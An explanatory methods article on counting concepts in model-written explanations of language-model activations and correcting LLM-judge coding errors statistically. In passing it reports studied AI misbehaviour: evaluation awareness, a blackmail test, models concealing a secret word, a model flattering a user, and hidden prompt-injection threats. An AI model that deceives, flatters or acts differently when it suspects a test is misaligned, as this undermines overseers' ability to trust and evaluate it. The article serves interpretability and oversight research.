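# Counting concepts in free-text explanations of AI models

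## How a written explanation becomes a count

Concept counting summarises the output of interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what happens inside a language model between the text that enters and the text that comes out. Some of these tools produce descriptions in ordinary English, and they can produce a great many. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) generated 4,705,657 short descriptions for one set of experiments. That is too many to read, and single descriptions often contain mistakes. Researchers therefore sort the descriptions into concept categories, which are named classes with a rule for membership, and report how often each category occurs.

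An explanation is a free-text description, written by a model, of an activation, of a component of a model or of a model's reasoning. Most of these descriptions are of activations. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token position, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called the activation for that layer and position. The activation holds information about the text so far and influences the next token, but a person looking at it sees only numbers.

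### Where the explanations come from

The first large collection dates from 2023 and describes neurons, the individual units inside a layer. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. The researchers ran GPT-2 on 50,000 texts and gave GPT-4 the 20 on which each neuron was most active, according to Bau Lab's course page *Automated Interpretability*. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activity on other text from the label alone, and the label's score was the correlation between predicted and real activity. Only about 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8 out of a maximum of 1.

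Part of the difficulty is that many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text. A sparse autoencoder avoids some of this. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline to label these features. They recorded which features were active over 10 million tokens of text, then showed a language model 40 snippets of 32 tokens for each feature, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for a description. Labels based only on the snippets that activated a feature most strongly were concise but missed much of what else activated it, while using snippets from the whole range of activation strengths sometimes produced labels too broad to mean much.

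A label of this kind covers a component's behaviour over many texts. A verbalizer is a language model trained to turn an activation into an explanation, so its output concerns one moment in one text. One type is the activation oracle. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples. The researcher inserts one or more activations into the oracle's prompt at placeholder tokens and adds a question, such as whether a review is positive. Anthropic tried activation oracles in its safety assessment of its model Claude Opus 4.6. The question can itself suggest the answer, in which case a count of "yes" answers partly reflects the question's wording.

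Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced them as a pair of language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation *h* at the point where a word would normally enter and writes an explanation *z* of four or five snippets. The reconstructor receives only *z* and computes from it a new list of numbers, *AR(z)*. Training rewards the verbalizer when the squared distance between *h* and *AR(z)* is small, and the reconstructor learns by regression to reduce the same distance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

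FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *AR(z)*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward doesn't require the description to be readable English, or even to be related to *h*. Verbalizers that started as plain copies of the model wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut, and trained both halves of the NLA on the resulting pairs of activation and summary. The warm start alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During later training, a Kullback–Leibler penalty keeps the verbalizer's word probabilities close to those it had after the warm start, so the explanations stay readable and keep the style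 of the summaries. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

The remaining source is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which researchers can code directly without access to activations. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note that such self-explanations are highly plausible but may not be faithful to the process that produced the answer. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) give a case where this matters in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. When a model repeats a user's false claim, its written reasoning may not reveal whether it was confused or was flattering the user.

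### Why researchers aggregate

Verbalizers invent details. In one explanation of a rhyming couplet about a carrot, the NLA quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading explanations for their themes, and they give more weight to a specific claim when it recurs over several tokens. In their tests, claims about the general subject of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Neuron labels require similar caution. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports high error rates even among the labels in which GPT-4 was most confident.

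Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example of counting a concept in written explanations. On 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, explanations from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) indicated that Claude thought it was being evaluated. The figure was less than 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai. Turning written explanations into a comparison like this requires several decisions.

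### From one explanation to a percentage

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model registers that it is being tested. It collects 20 transcripts from a coding test and 20 from ordinary use. Verbalizing every token costs too much (the Claude NLAs generate about 500 tokens of text per activation), so the team draws 10 token positions at random from each transcript. A verbalizer picks its words partly by chance and can describe the same activation differently on a second run. The team therefore generates two explanations per position. One of them, invented for this example, reads:

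> The text is a bug-fix request in the style of a programming exercise, with one failing test supplied. The situation looks staged, probably to check how the assistant behaves. An earlier comment by an engineer named Priya mentions the discount function. The final word "the" begins a phrase naming the faulty line.

The next step is coding, which means assigning explanations to categories. It needs a codebook that defines each category, lists what to include and exclude, and gives examples. The team's category is "takes the situation for a test", and its codebook excludes mere descriptions of format, so only the second snippet counts. Real studies make equally fine distinctions. The grader that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used accepted a mention of a "GPQA-style question", GPQA being a science benchmark, but rejected a mention of an Indian chemistry exam format.

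Whatever applies the categories is the coder. Apart from people, coders fall into three families:

- A word list assigns an explanation to a category when it contains certain strings, as when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched explanations for the names of languages.
- A clustering procedure converts each text into numbers and groups the texts that lie close together, leaving the groups to be named afterwards; OpenAI's researchers did this with the neuron labels and had GPT-4 name the groups, as a passage quoted by Willison (2023) describes.
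- An LLM judge is a language model prompted to apply the codebook to each text, like the one from which Torrielli and colleagues obtained a yes or no for every explanation.

The team must also settle the unit of counting, meaning what adds one to the count. The invented explanation contains four claims, one of which belongs to the category. If claims are the unit, it adds one to the count and four to the total. If explanations are the unit, it adds one to each. Had the other explanation of the same activation also met the rule, the pair would still add only one when the unit is the token position, and a transcript counts once however many of its positions qualify. With four claims in every explanation, the team's results might look like this:

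| Unit of counting | Units per condition | In category, coding test | In category, ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 1,600 | 12 (0.75%) | 6 (0.38%) |
| Explanation | 400 | 10 (2.5%) | 5 (1.25%) |
| Token position | 200 | 8 (4%) | 4 (2%) |
| Transcript | 20 | 6 (30%) | 1 (5%) |

All four rows summarise the same coded text, but the percentage for the coding test ranges from under 1 to 30. The comparison between conditions also changes. The category is twice as common in the test as in ordinary use when counted by the first three units, and six times as common when counted by transcript. This is because all the hits in ordinary use come from a single conversation, perhaps one in which a user was designing an evaluation. All the rows are correct, but the transcript row measures how widespread the category is, while the position row measures how much of the sampled material it takes up.

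The percentage of transcripts flagged also depends on how many tokens are sampled from each. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 response tokens per transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 explanations was positive, a rule they call arbitrary. If each explanation independently had a 2% chance of being coded positive, this rule would flag 18% of a model's transcripts at 10 tokens each and 64% of the same model's transcripts at 50. Such percentages are comparable only when the same number of tokens is sampled per transcript, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using theirs to compare conditions, not as an absolute level.

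Torrielli and colleagues show how much counts can differ depending on the unit. They generated an explanation for every token position in transcripts that contained a known threat, such as an instruction hidden in a document to hijack the model. On three of their four datasets, only 1.3% to 30% of positions produced an explanation about the threat. Yet explaining just 5% of positions, chosen by their place in the chat structure, achieved 95.8% of the success rate of explaining all of them, where success meant obtaining an explanation about the threat. This method finds threats efficiently, but it is a poor way to estimate the share of positions that produce relevant explanations because it favours positions where they are likely.

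When the explanations are labels for neurons or features, the natural unit to count is the component, and each label counts once, however often its component is active. In one large sparse autoencoder that Paulo and colleagues examined, an average of 15% of features never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. The percentage of features that concern law therefore doesn't measure how much of the model's activity concerns law.

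### Sampling error, coding error and explanation error

Sampling error arises because the team looked at only 200 positions per condition. If the positions were independent draws, the 4% in the table would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, and four times as many positions would halve it. Positions within one transcript tend to resemble each other, so adding new transcripts usually reduces the error more than adding positions from the old ones.

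How much a sample misses depends on how the content is spread across the text. Bazzani and Mossing studied models trained to conceal a secret word, and explanations of those models mentioned the word far more often at the start of the model's reply than elsewhere. When a model had fabricated a fact, explanations from anywhere in the fabricated passage were about equally likely to mention the fabrication. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Claude's written reasoning contained suspicion of a test more often than the NLA measure detected it, apparently because 50 tokens drawn from a reply of several thousand mostly missed the short passage where the suspicion appeared. But even the explanations of tokens next to that passage showed no sign of the suspicion, so denser sampling might not have closed the gap.

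Coding error is a mismatch between the category and what the explanation says. If an LLM judge put the invented explanation into the category because of its first snippet, the one about a programming exercise, it would be applying the rule wrongly, even though the explanation does belong there. If that snippet stood alone, the same mistake would add a false member to the count. A coder's sensitivity is the fraction of true members that it catches, and its specificity is the fraction of non-members that it leaves out. Suppose 12 of the team's 400 test explanations meet the rule, and the judge selected 10, of which 9 meet it and 1 does not. The judge's sensitivity is 9 out of 12, or 75%, and its specificity is 387 out of 388, or 99.7%. The true share, the fraction of units that belong to the category, is 3%, and the observed share, the fraction that the coder puts there, is 2.5%.

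More explanations would bring the observed share closer to a fixed value, but that value depends on the coder's two rates as well as on the true share. A poorly defined rule has a similar effect even when the judge follows it exactly. On Tensor Trust, a collection of hijacking attacks, the judge used by Torrielli and colleagues accepted explanations at 68% to 86% of positions. The Tensor Trust prompts tell the model to protect an access code, and the judge's question about the threat was broad enough to include explanations that only described the model obeying that instruction.

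Explanation error remains even if the coding is perfect. Anyone can check the transcript to see whether the engineer named Priya exists. It is much harder to check whether the situation "looks staged" to the model, which is the claim the team is counting. Even the "true share" is only the share of texts that belong to a category, whether or not those texts are true of the model.

Some explanation errors are random and rarely add up to a theme, but others have a common cause. Every NLA explanation comes from a verbalizer trained on the same kind of summaries, and every feature label written only from the strongest examples omits the weaker ones. Repetition is therefore weak protection against mistakes the verbalizer makes regularly. An experiment in Denamganaï's *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that the training reward does little to remove such mistakes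 either. Denamganaï used an NLA's own reconstructor to test which of two accounts better matched an activation. The correct account beat one written for a different conversation in all 320 comparisons, but it beat a fluent account with a single falsified claim only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The 60.2% figure comes from 35 cases and one released NLA, with a standard error of 6.7 points, so it is compatible with no ability to tell the two accounts apart. The falsified claims also concerned only the content of conversations. The experiment did not test claims about the model's own processing, which matter most in a count of suspected tests.

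Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe a possible systematic error in that category. An activation might encode that a prompt is artificial, or laid out like a benchmark, without encoding any belief about being tested. A verbalizer that regularly described such an activation as "the model suspects a test" would inflate the count by the same proportion in 400,000 explanations as in 400.

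## What coding errors do to a count: the theory

A coder that makes mistakes at fixed rates turns each true share into a predictable observed share. Let θ be the true share, *p* the observed share, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. Members of the category make up a fraction θ of the texts, and the coder catches a fraction *Se* of them. Non-members make up the other 1 − θ, and the coder wrongly marks a fraction 1 − *Sp* of those, which is its false positive rate. Adding the two groups gives the misclassification formula:

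*p* = *Se* × θ + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − θ)

Suppose that 3% of a team's 10,000 explanations belong to its category, and that its LLM judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. On average the judge will sort them like this:

| | Belongs | Does not belong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge marks it | 270 | 291 | 561 |
| Judge leaves it out | 30 | 9,409 | 9,439 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

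The judge codes 9,679 explanations correctly, or 96.8% of them. But it reports a share of 5.6%, nearly double the true share of 3%, and 291 of its 561 marks (52%) are false. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a coder that never marked anything would be right 97% of the time and would report that the concept doesn't occur.

The overcount arises because there are 32 non-members for every member, so a small error rate among the non-members produces more marks than a high success rate among the members. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, distinguish systematic error from random error, which they say does not consistently push labels in one direction. That describes scores on a scale fairly well, but random errors in yes-or-no labels for a rare concept raise the count. A judge that flipped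 3% of the labels at random would report 5.8% in this example, because nearly all the labels it could flip are noes.

Misses matter more as the category becomes more common. With these error rates, false positives and misses cancel when the true share is about 23%. The judge overcounts below that share and undercounts above it, reporting 55% when the true share is 60%. This cancellation can hide many errors. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendations that may not exist in a shop's catalogue, the judge made 8 false positives and 16 misses, but these 24 errors moved the overall rate by only 4 percentage points. The rate was usable, but the labels on individual items were less reliable than this small change suggests.

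### Rare categories

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, worked out what happens as a category becomes rarer. Their system estimates the share of views on Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, that go to content violating a given policy, and an LLM does the coding. Writing *f* for the false positive rate, the relative error of the count is:

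(*p* − θ) / θ = *f* / θ − (1 − *Se* + *f*)

The first term grows without limit as θ shrinks, while the second, which contains the misses, stays within fixed bounds. At a true share of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all marks false, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 overstates the share by 90%. At the same false positive rate, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.50 would overstate it by 50%, so lower sensitivity would make the count more accurate. The judge from the example above, with a specificity of 0.97, would report 3.1% for a concept present in 0.1% of the explanations, and 97% of its marks would be false.

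Dobi and colleagues therefore tune the judge's prompt to lower the false positive rate first, while keeping a minimum sensitivity. They are also more suspicious of sudden rises in a rare category than of falls, because coding errors mostly inflate rare counts. After a rise, they run the judge again on the same items and send the most influential positives to experts. The experts usually find material just outside the policy, and seldom anything harmless.

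### Working backwards to the true share

Given the two error rates, a team can reverse the calculation. The misclassification formula rearranges to *p* = (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) × θ + (1 − *Sp*). Subtracting the false positive rate and dividing by the bracket gives:

θ = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

In the example this is (0.0561 − 0.03) / 0.87, which gives the true share of 3%. The formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for results from LLM judges. The 3% still includes any explanations that describe the model incorrectly.

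The denominator is Youden's index, *J*. It equals 1 for a perfect coder and 0 for one that marks members and non-members at the same rate, in which case the observed share contains no information about the true share. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies every error in the numerator.

For a rare category the result depends heavily on the specificity. If the team in the example believed its judge's specificity to be 0.96 when it was really 0.97, it would compute a true share of 1.9%, and if it believed 0.98 it would compute 4.1%. Mistaking the sensitivity by ten points in either direction would give 2.7% or 3.4%. Dobi and colleagues express the same asymmetry in an approximate variance for the corrected share:

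Var(θ) ≈ [Var(*p*) + θ² × Var(*Se*) + (1 − θ)² × Var(*f*)] / *J*²

With θ at 3%, the weight on the sensitivity term is 0.0009 and the weight on the false positive term is 0.94. Estimating a small false positive rate precisely takes many hand-coded non-members, so Dobi and colleagues size their validation sets accordingly. They correct the published figure only when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the observed share, and in the example the rate is more than half that share.

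*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the estimator. Its judge classified 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers as similar or not. On a hand-labelled set, the judge caught 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. Any observed share of similar pairs below 3.2% gives a negative corrected share, which the researchers set to zero. That threshold comes from three mistakes in 94 pairs, a sample too small to distinguish a false positive rate of 1% from one of 9%.

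Impossible values turn up often when the calibration data are thin or don't match the texts the judge goes on to code:

- In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue rested on 3 labels, and three of four corrected shares fell below zero.
- *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) reports corrected accuracies above 100% in 30 of 35 cases. For 28 of them the whole confidence interval lay above 100%, which rules out sampling noise as the explanation.
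- In one batch examined in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring an automated transaction agent flagged nothing, while people confirmed 23 defects. The formula returned zero or less, since no rescaling can recover members of which the judge marked none.

These failures are at least visible. A wrong specificity that happens to produce a plausible number gives no such warning.

### Comparing two conditions

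Researchers who count concepts often care less about the level than about a comparison, such as test transcripts against ordinary ones. If the coder has the same error rates in both conditions, 1 − *Sp* cancels in the subtraction, and the observed difference is *J* times the true difference. With true shares of 3% and 6%, the observed shares for the example judge are 5.6% and 8.2%, so the difference shrinks from 3 percentage points to 2.6, a factor of 0.87.

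Coding errors distort ratios more. False positives inflate both the numerator and the denominator, so "twice as common" becomes about 1.5 times as common. If the true shares were 0.3% and 0.6%, the judge's measured shares would be 3.3% and 3.5%, and the doubling would look like an 8% increase.

Equal error rates can thus hide a difference, but they can't create one or account for a large observed gap. Anthropic's NLA figures were 26% on SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% in ordinary conversations, so false positives affected less than 1% of the ordinary conversations. An equal rate on the programming problems would explain almost none of the 26%.

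But the rates may well differ between conditions. For example, the codebook for the category "takes the situation for a test" excludes mere descriptions of format. Explanations from a programming test will contain many such descriptions, and a judge is more likely to accept those by mistake than an explanation about cooking. Suppose the judge's specificity for this category is 0.93 in the programming test and 0.97 in ordinary use. If the true share is 3% in both, the judge reports 9.5% and 5.6%, and the difference is due entirely to coding errors. If the true share is 3% in the test and 6% in ordinary use, the judge reports 9.5% and 8.2%, so the condition with the lower true share has the higher reported share.

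Correcting both conditions with one set of error rates makes the spurious difference between them larger. Applying the ordinary-use rates to the coding test's 9.5% gives a "corrected" share of 7.5%. The difference grows from 3.9 to 4.5 points because the formula divides it by *J*, which is 0.87 here. With a *J* of 0.2, the division would multiply the difference by five.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this sort in real data. The category was "correct answer", and the two conditions were Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, had a *J* of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, and a Rogan–Gladen correction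 with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind. Correcting each model's score with its own error rates removed the false confidence in Qwen's lead, but the interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

On mathematics questions the two models were nearly tied, and the confidence interval for the difference in *J* included zero, so using the same error rates for both seemed defensible. Correcting with shared rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler concludes that an interval for the difference in *J* that includes zero is necessary for sharing error rates but not sufficient. Concept counts therefore need a hand-coded sample from each condition, even when the same judge applies the same codebook to both.

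### Several categories at once

A judge's specificity can change between conditions even when the judge's behaviour does not. The confusion matrix, which lists how often the judge assigns texts from each true category to each available category, shows why. Suppose every explanation belongs to exactly one of three categories: it treats the situation as a test, it only describes a test-like format, or it does neither. Each column of the matrix below adds up to 1.

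| Judge's choice | Truly "test" | Truly "format" | Truly neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Test" | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.005 |
| "Format" | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Neither | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.965 |

If the true shares are 3%, 12% and 85%, the judge puts 0.90 × 3% + 0.15 × 12% + 0.005 × 85% = 4.9% of the explanations into "test". If descriptions of format rise to 40% of the explanations while "test" stays at 3%, the same judge with the same matrix puts 9.0% into "test". Its specificity for "test" drops from 97.7% to 93.5% only because more of the non-members are now descriptions of format, which it miscodes as "test" more often than the rest.

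In matrix notation, the observed shares are **p** = *M***θ**, where *M* is the confusion matrix and **θ** is the list of true shares. The correction inverts the matrix to get the true shares, **θ** = *M*⁻¹**p**. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) mentions this inversion alongside the Rogan–Gladen estimator as a long-standing approach. With two categories, the two methods are identical. In the example, the inversion gives 3% for both pools, while a single-category correction using the first pool's sensitivity and specificity would give 7.6% for the second.

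This method requires more hand-coding. Three categories require six independent error rates and ten require ninety, and the hand-coded sample must include enough true members of each category to estimate its column. If the judge can hardly distinguish two categories, their columns are nearly equal and the inversion becomes unstable, as division by a small *J* does. A team can then merge the two categories or rewrite the codebook so that they differ more clearly. The method also requires each text to have only one true category. An explanation with four claims often belongs to several, so the team can count claims instead of texts or treat each category as a separate yes-or-no question.

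### When a single hit flags a transcript

Flagging a transcript when any one of its explanations is positive changes the error rates sharply. If *f* is the chance that the coder wrongly marks a non-member, it leaves out one non-member with probability 1 − *f* and leaves out *k* of them, provided the errors are independent, with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. A transcript without a single true member is therefore flagged with probability:

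1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

The table gives the results for 50 explanations per transcript, as in the NLA measure of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The last column shows how a stricter rule that requires two hits would perform.

| False positive rate per explanation | Empty transcripts flagged by one hit | Empty transcripts flagged by two hits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 8.9% |
| 3% | 78.2% | 44.5% |

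To keep false flags at 1% of transcripts under the one-hit rule, the judge can wrongly mark only about one in 5,000 non-members. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, people would have to check about 15,000 non-members by hand and find no false positives. Requiring two hits takes less checking, but it misses transcripts in which the concept truly appears only once.

The one-hit rule does improve sensitivity. If a transcript contains three true members and the judge independently catches each with probability 0.90, it misses all three only once in a thousand times. A correction at transcript level must therefore use transcript-level error rates, which can differ greatly from the rates for single explanations. *Catching One in Five* describes a mismatch of this kind. Its sensitivity figure was for patterns of defects, but its observed share was for turns in a conversation, so the paper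 calls its corrected figures illustrative.

Independence is a strong assumption. A judge that misreads one explanation because the system prompt mentions "evaluation criteria" will probably misread others from the same transcript for the same reason. Suppose the false positive rate is 0.1% in nine transcripts out of ten and 9.1% in the tenth. The average is still 1%, but the one-hit rule flags 14% of empty transcripts instead of 39.5%. In the extreme case, where the judge miscodes either all 50 explanations in a transcript or none, the rule flags 1%. The formula therefore tends to overstate false flags when errors cluster, and hand-coding whole transcripts is the only reliable way to learn the real rate.

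### Explanations that resemble each other

Ignoring the clustering of explanations within transcripts also makes a count look more precise than it is. The size of this effect depends on the intraclass correlation ρ, the correlation between the labels of two explanations from the same transcript. This correlation is 0 when labels within a transcript are unrelated and 1 when they all agree.

With *k* explanations from each transcript, every label is correlated with *k* − 1 others, and the variance of the overall share grows by the factor 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of explanations *N* by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent explanations that would be equally precise:

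*N*eff = *N* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

Suppose the 10,000 explanations come from 200 transcripts, with 50 from each. At ρ = 0.1, the factor is 5.9 and the effective sample size is about 1,700. An observed share of 5.6% then has a standard error of 0.56 percentage points, compared with 0.23 if the explanations were treated as independent. At ρ = 1, the effective sample size is 200, the number of transcripts. Sampling more positions from the same 200 transcripts cannot raise the effective sample size above 200/ρ, which is 2,000 at ρ = 0.1.

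(Dobi and colleagues also report an "effective sample size", but theirs adjusts for unequal sampling weights and not for items that resemble each other.)

A cluster bootstrap avoids the need to estimate ρ. It draws whole transcripts at random with replacement, recomputes the share, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the share varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does this with scientific papers as the clusters. In each of 10,000 rounds, it draws 82 papers, draws new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity to reflect the uncertainty from the small calibration set, and reapplies the Rogan–Gladen formula. The resulting interval accounts for uncertainty from both the sampling of papers and the calibration, but not for possible differences in the judge's error rates between papers.

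Clustering also matters for hand-coding. If 500 hand-coded explanations come from only ten transcripts, we learn a lot about how the judge handles those ten but little about how it handles the other 190, so it's better to spread the hand-coding over as many transcripts as possible.

### Correcting with a hand-coded random sample

The Rogan–Gladen estimator needs error rates that hold for the texts the team is counting. If the team draws a random sample from those same texts and has people code it, it can correct the count without estimating sensitivity or specificity at all. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does this by measuring how far the judge's count differs from the people's count in the sample and subtracting that difference from the judge's count everywhere else:

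PPI estimate = judge's share in the rest − (judge's share in the sample − people's share in the sample)

Suppose people code a random 500 of the 10,000 explanations. The judge marks 28 of the 500 and people mark 15. 13 explanations are in both sets, so the judge has 15 false positives and 2 misses. The judge's share in the sample is 5.6% and the people's is 3.0%, a difference of 2.6 points. If the judge also marks 5.6% of the remaining 9,500, the corrected share is 5.6% − 2.6% = 3.0%.

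The hand-labeled sample alone gave 3.0%, so the 9,500 judge labels are useful only if they make the estimate more precise. Here they make it less precise. The hand sample has a standard error of √(0.03 × 0.97 / 500), or 0.76 points. The PPI estimate has two sources of variance. The judge's share among the 9,500 explanations adds very little, but the 2.6-point difference adds more because its estimate uses only 500 items. Each item contributes +1 to this difference if it is a false positive, −1 if it is a miss and 0 otherwise. The variance per item is 17/500 − 0.026² = 0.0333, compared with 0.0291 for the hand labels. Together, the two sources give a standard error of 0.85 points.

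This happens because the disagreement between the judge and the people is harder to estimate than the share itself. They disagree on 17 items, while only 15 items belong to the category. For a rare category, plain PPI improves on the hand sample roughly when the judge has more true positives than false positives. In this example half of the judge's marks are wrong, so it is at that threshold no matter how many explanations it codes.

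Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, address this by giving the judge's contribution a weight λ:

weighted estimate = people's share in the sample + λ × (judge's share in the rest − judge's share in the sample)

At λ = 0 this is the hand sample alone, and at λ = 1 it is plain PPI. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, even if the judge is biased, because the judge's two shares have the same expected value. The team can therefore choose the weight purely for precision. Chen and colleagues give the best weight as the fraction of explanations that only the judge has coded, times the covariance between the people's and the judge's labels, divided by the variance of the judge's labels. Here that is 0.95 × 0.0243 / 0.0529, or 0.44.

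If the judge had marked 6.2% of the remaining explanations instead of 5.6%, the weighted estimate would rise from 3.0% to about 3.3%, while plain PPI would rise by the full 0.6 points. The smaller response reflects how often the judge's marks are wrong. The standard errors for the four estimates in this case are:

| Method | Estimated share | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand sample alone | 3.0% | 0.76 |
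| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from the sample | 3.0% | 1.0 |
| Plain PPI | 3.0% | 0.85 |
| PPI with weight 0.44 | 3.0% | 0.61 |

The weighted estimate is as precise as about 790 hand-coded explanations would be, so the 9,500 judge labels saved the team about 290 hand codes, a modest saving for a judge with 96.6% agreement in the sample. The ranking of the three correction methods holds generally. Chen and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no labels in large samples, optimally weighted PPI is at least as precise as plain PPI, which is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge. In their simulations with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of weighted PPI.

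These comparisons rely on large-sample approximations, but there are only 15 members. The team estimates the weight and the share from the same 500 items, which introduces a small bias. A symmetrical interval around a small share can also extend below zero. Chen and colleagues compute their intervals on the logit scale, log(θ/(1 − θ)), which keeps them between 0 and 1.

### Choosing what people should code

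A simple random sample spends most of the hand-coding on explanations that plainly don't belong. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed for social scientists, lets a team concentrate on the more informative items. It requires that the team know each item's probability π of selection for hand-coding, and that no probability be zero. A statistical model predicts each item's label from the judge's label and anything else that is known about it, giving a prediction *g*. The method then assigns each item a corrected value:

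corrected value = *g* + (*R* / π) × (*Y* − *g*)

*Y* is the human coder's label, and *R* is 1 if a person coded the item and 0 otherwise. An item that nobody coded keeps its prediction. For a hand-coded item, dividing by π lets its prediction error represent the errors of similar unchecked items. The estimated share is the average of all corrected values. Egami and colleagues split the items into groups and predict each group with a model fitted to the others, so that no model is tested on its own training data.

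The judge in the earlier example marked 561 of 10,000 explanations. The team now has people code 250 of the marked explanations (π = 0.45) and 250 of the 9,439 unmarked ones (π = 0.026). If they find 120 members in the first group and 1 in the second, the predictions are about 0.48 for a marked explanation and 0.004 for an unmarked one. A coded explanation from the marked group gets the value 0.48 + 0.52/0.45, or about 1.6, if it is a member, and about −0.6 if it is not. These values make no sense as labels for single items, but their average is right, and the estimated share is 3.1%.

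If the judge has the error rates assumed earlier, this design has a standard error of about 0.4 points, half that of a random sample of 500 items. Its weakness is that very small selection probabilities, though they save work, let a few discoveries dominate the result. The one member found in the second group stands for about 38 explanations, so finding none would have lowered the estimate to 2.7% and finding two would have raised it to 3.4%.

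The corrected values can also serve as the outcome in a regression, for instance to compare conditions while adjusting for transcript length. Egami and colleagues designed the method for this purpose. In their simulation, a regression on uncorrected labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

In confidence-driven inference, the judge gives each explanation a label and a confidence score, and the team gives explanations with low confidence a higher probability of being hand-coded. The team then weights each human correction by the inverse of that probability, as in design-based supervised learning. Because the known probabilities correct for the uneven selection, the estimate doesn't depend on the confidence scores being accurate, but the gain in precision does. If the judge is wrong just as often when its confidence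 is high, the extra hand-coding isn't directed at explanations where errors are more common, and errors among the high-confidence explanations receive large weights.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Model Hacking* that, on real datasets, both of these methods reduced false findings but missed more real effects.

### What the corrections assume

The Rogan–Gladen estimator and the confusion matrix assume that the coder's error rates are the same in the calibration texts and in the texts to be counted. If they are, a team can reuse one set of hand-coded texts for new collections. PPI makes no assumption about how the judge errs, so error rates may vary from item to item. It does assume that the hand-coded items are a random sample from the same pool as the rest, which rules out a sample from last month's transcripts or from only one of two conditions. Fiedler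 shows that reusing a PPI sample for a different pool requires a weight of 1/*J*, which makes the method the same as Rogan–Gladen and just as sensitive to mismatched error rates.

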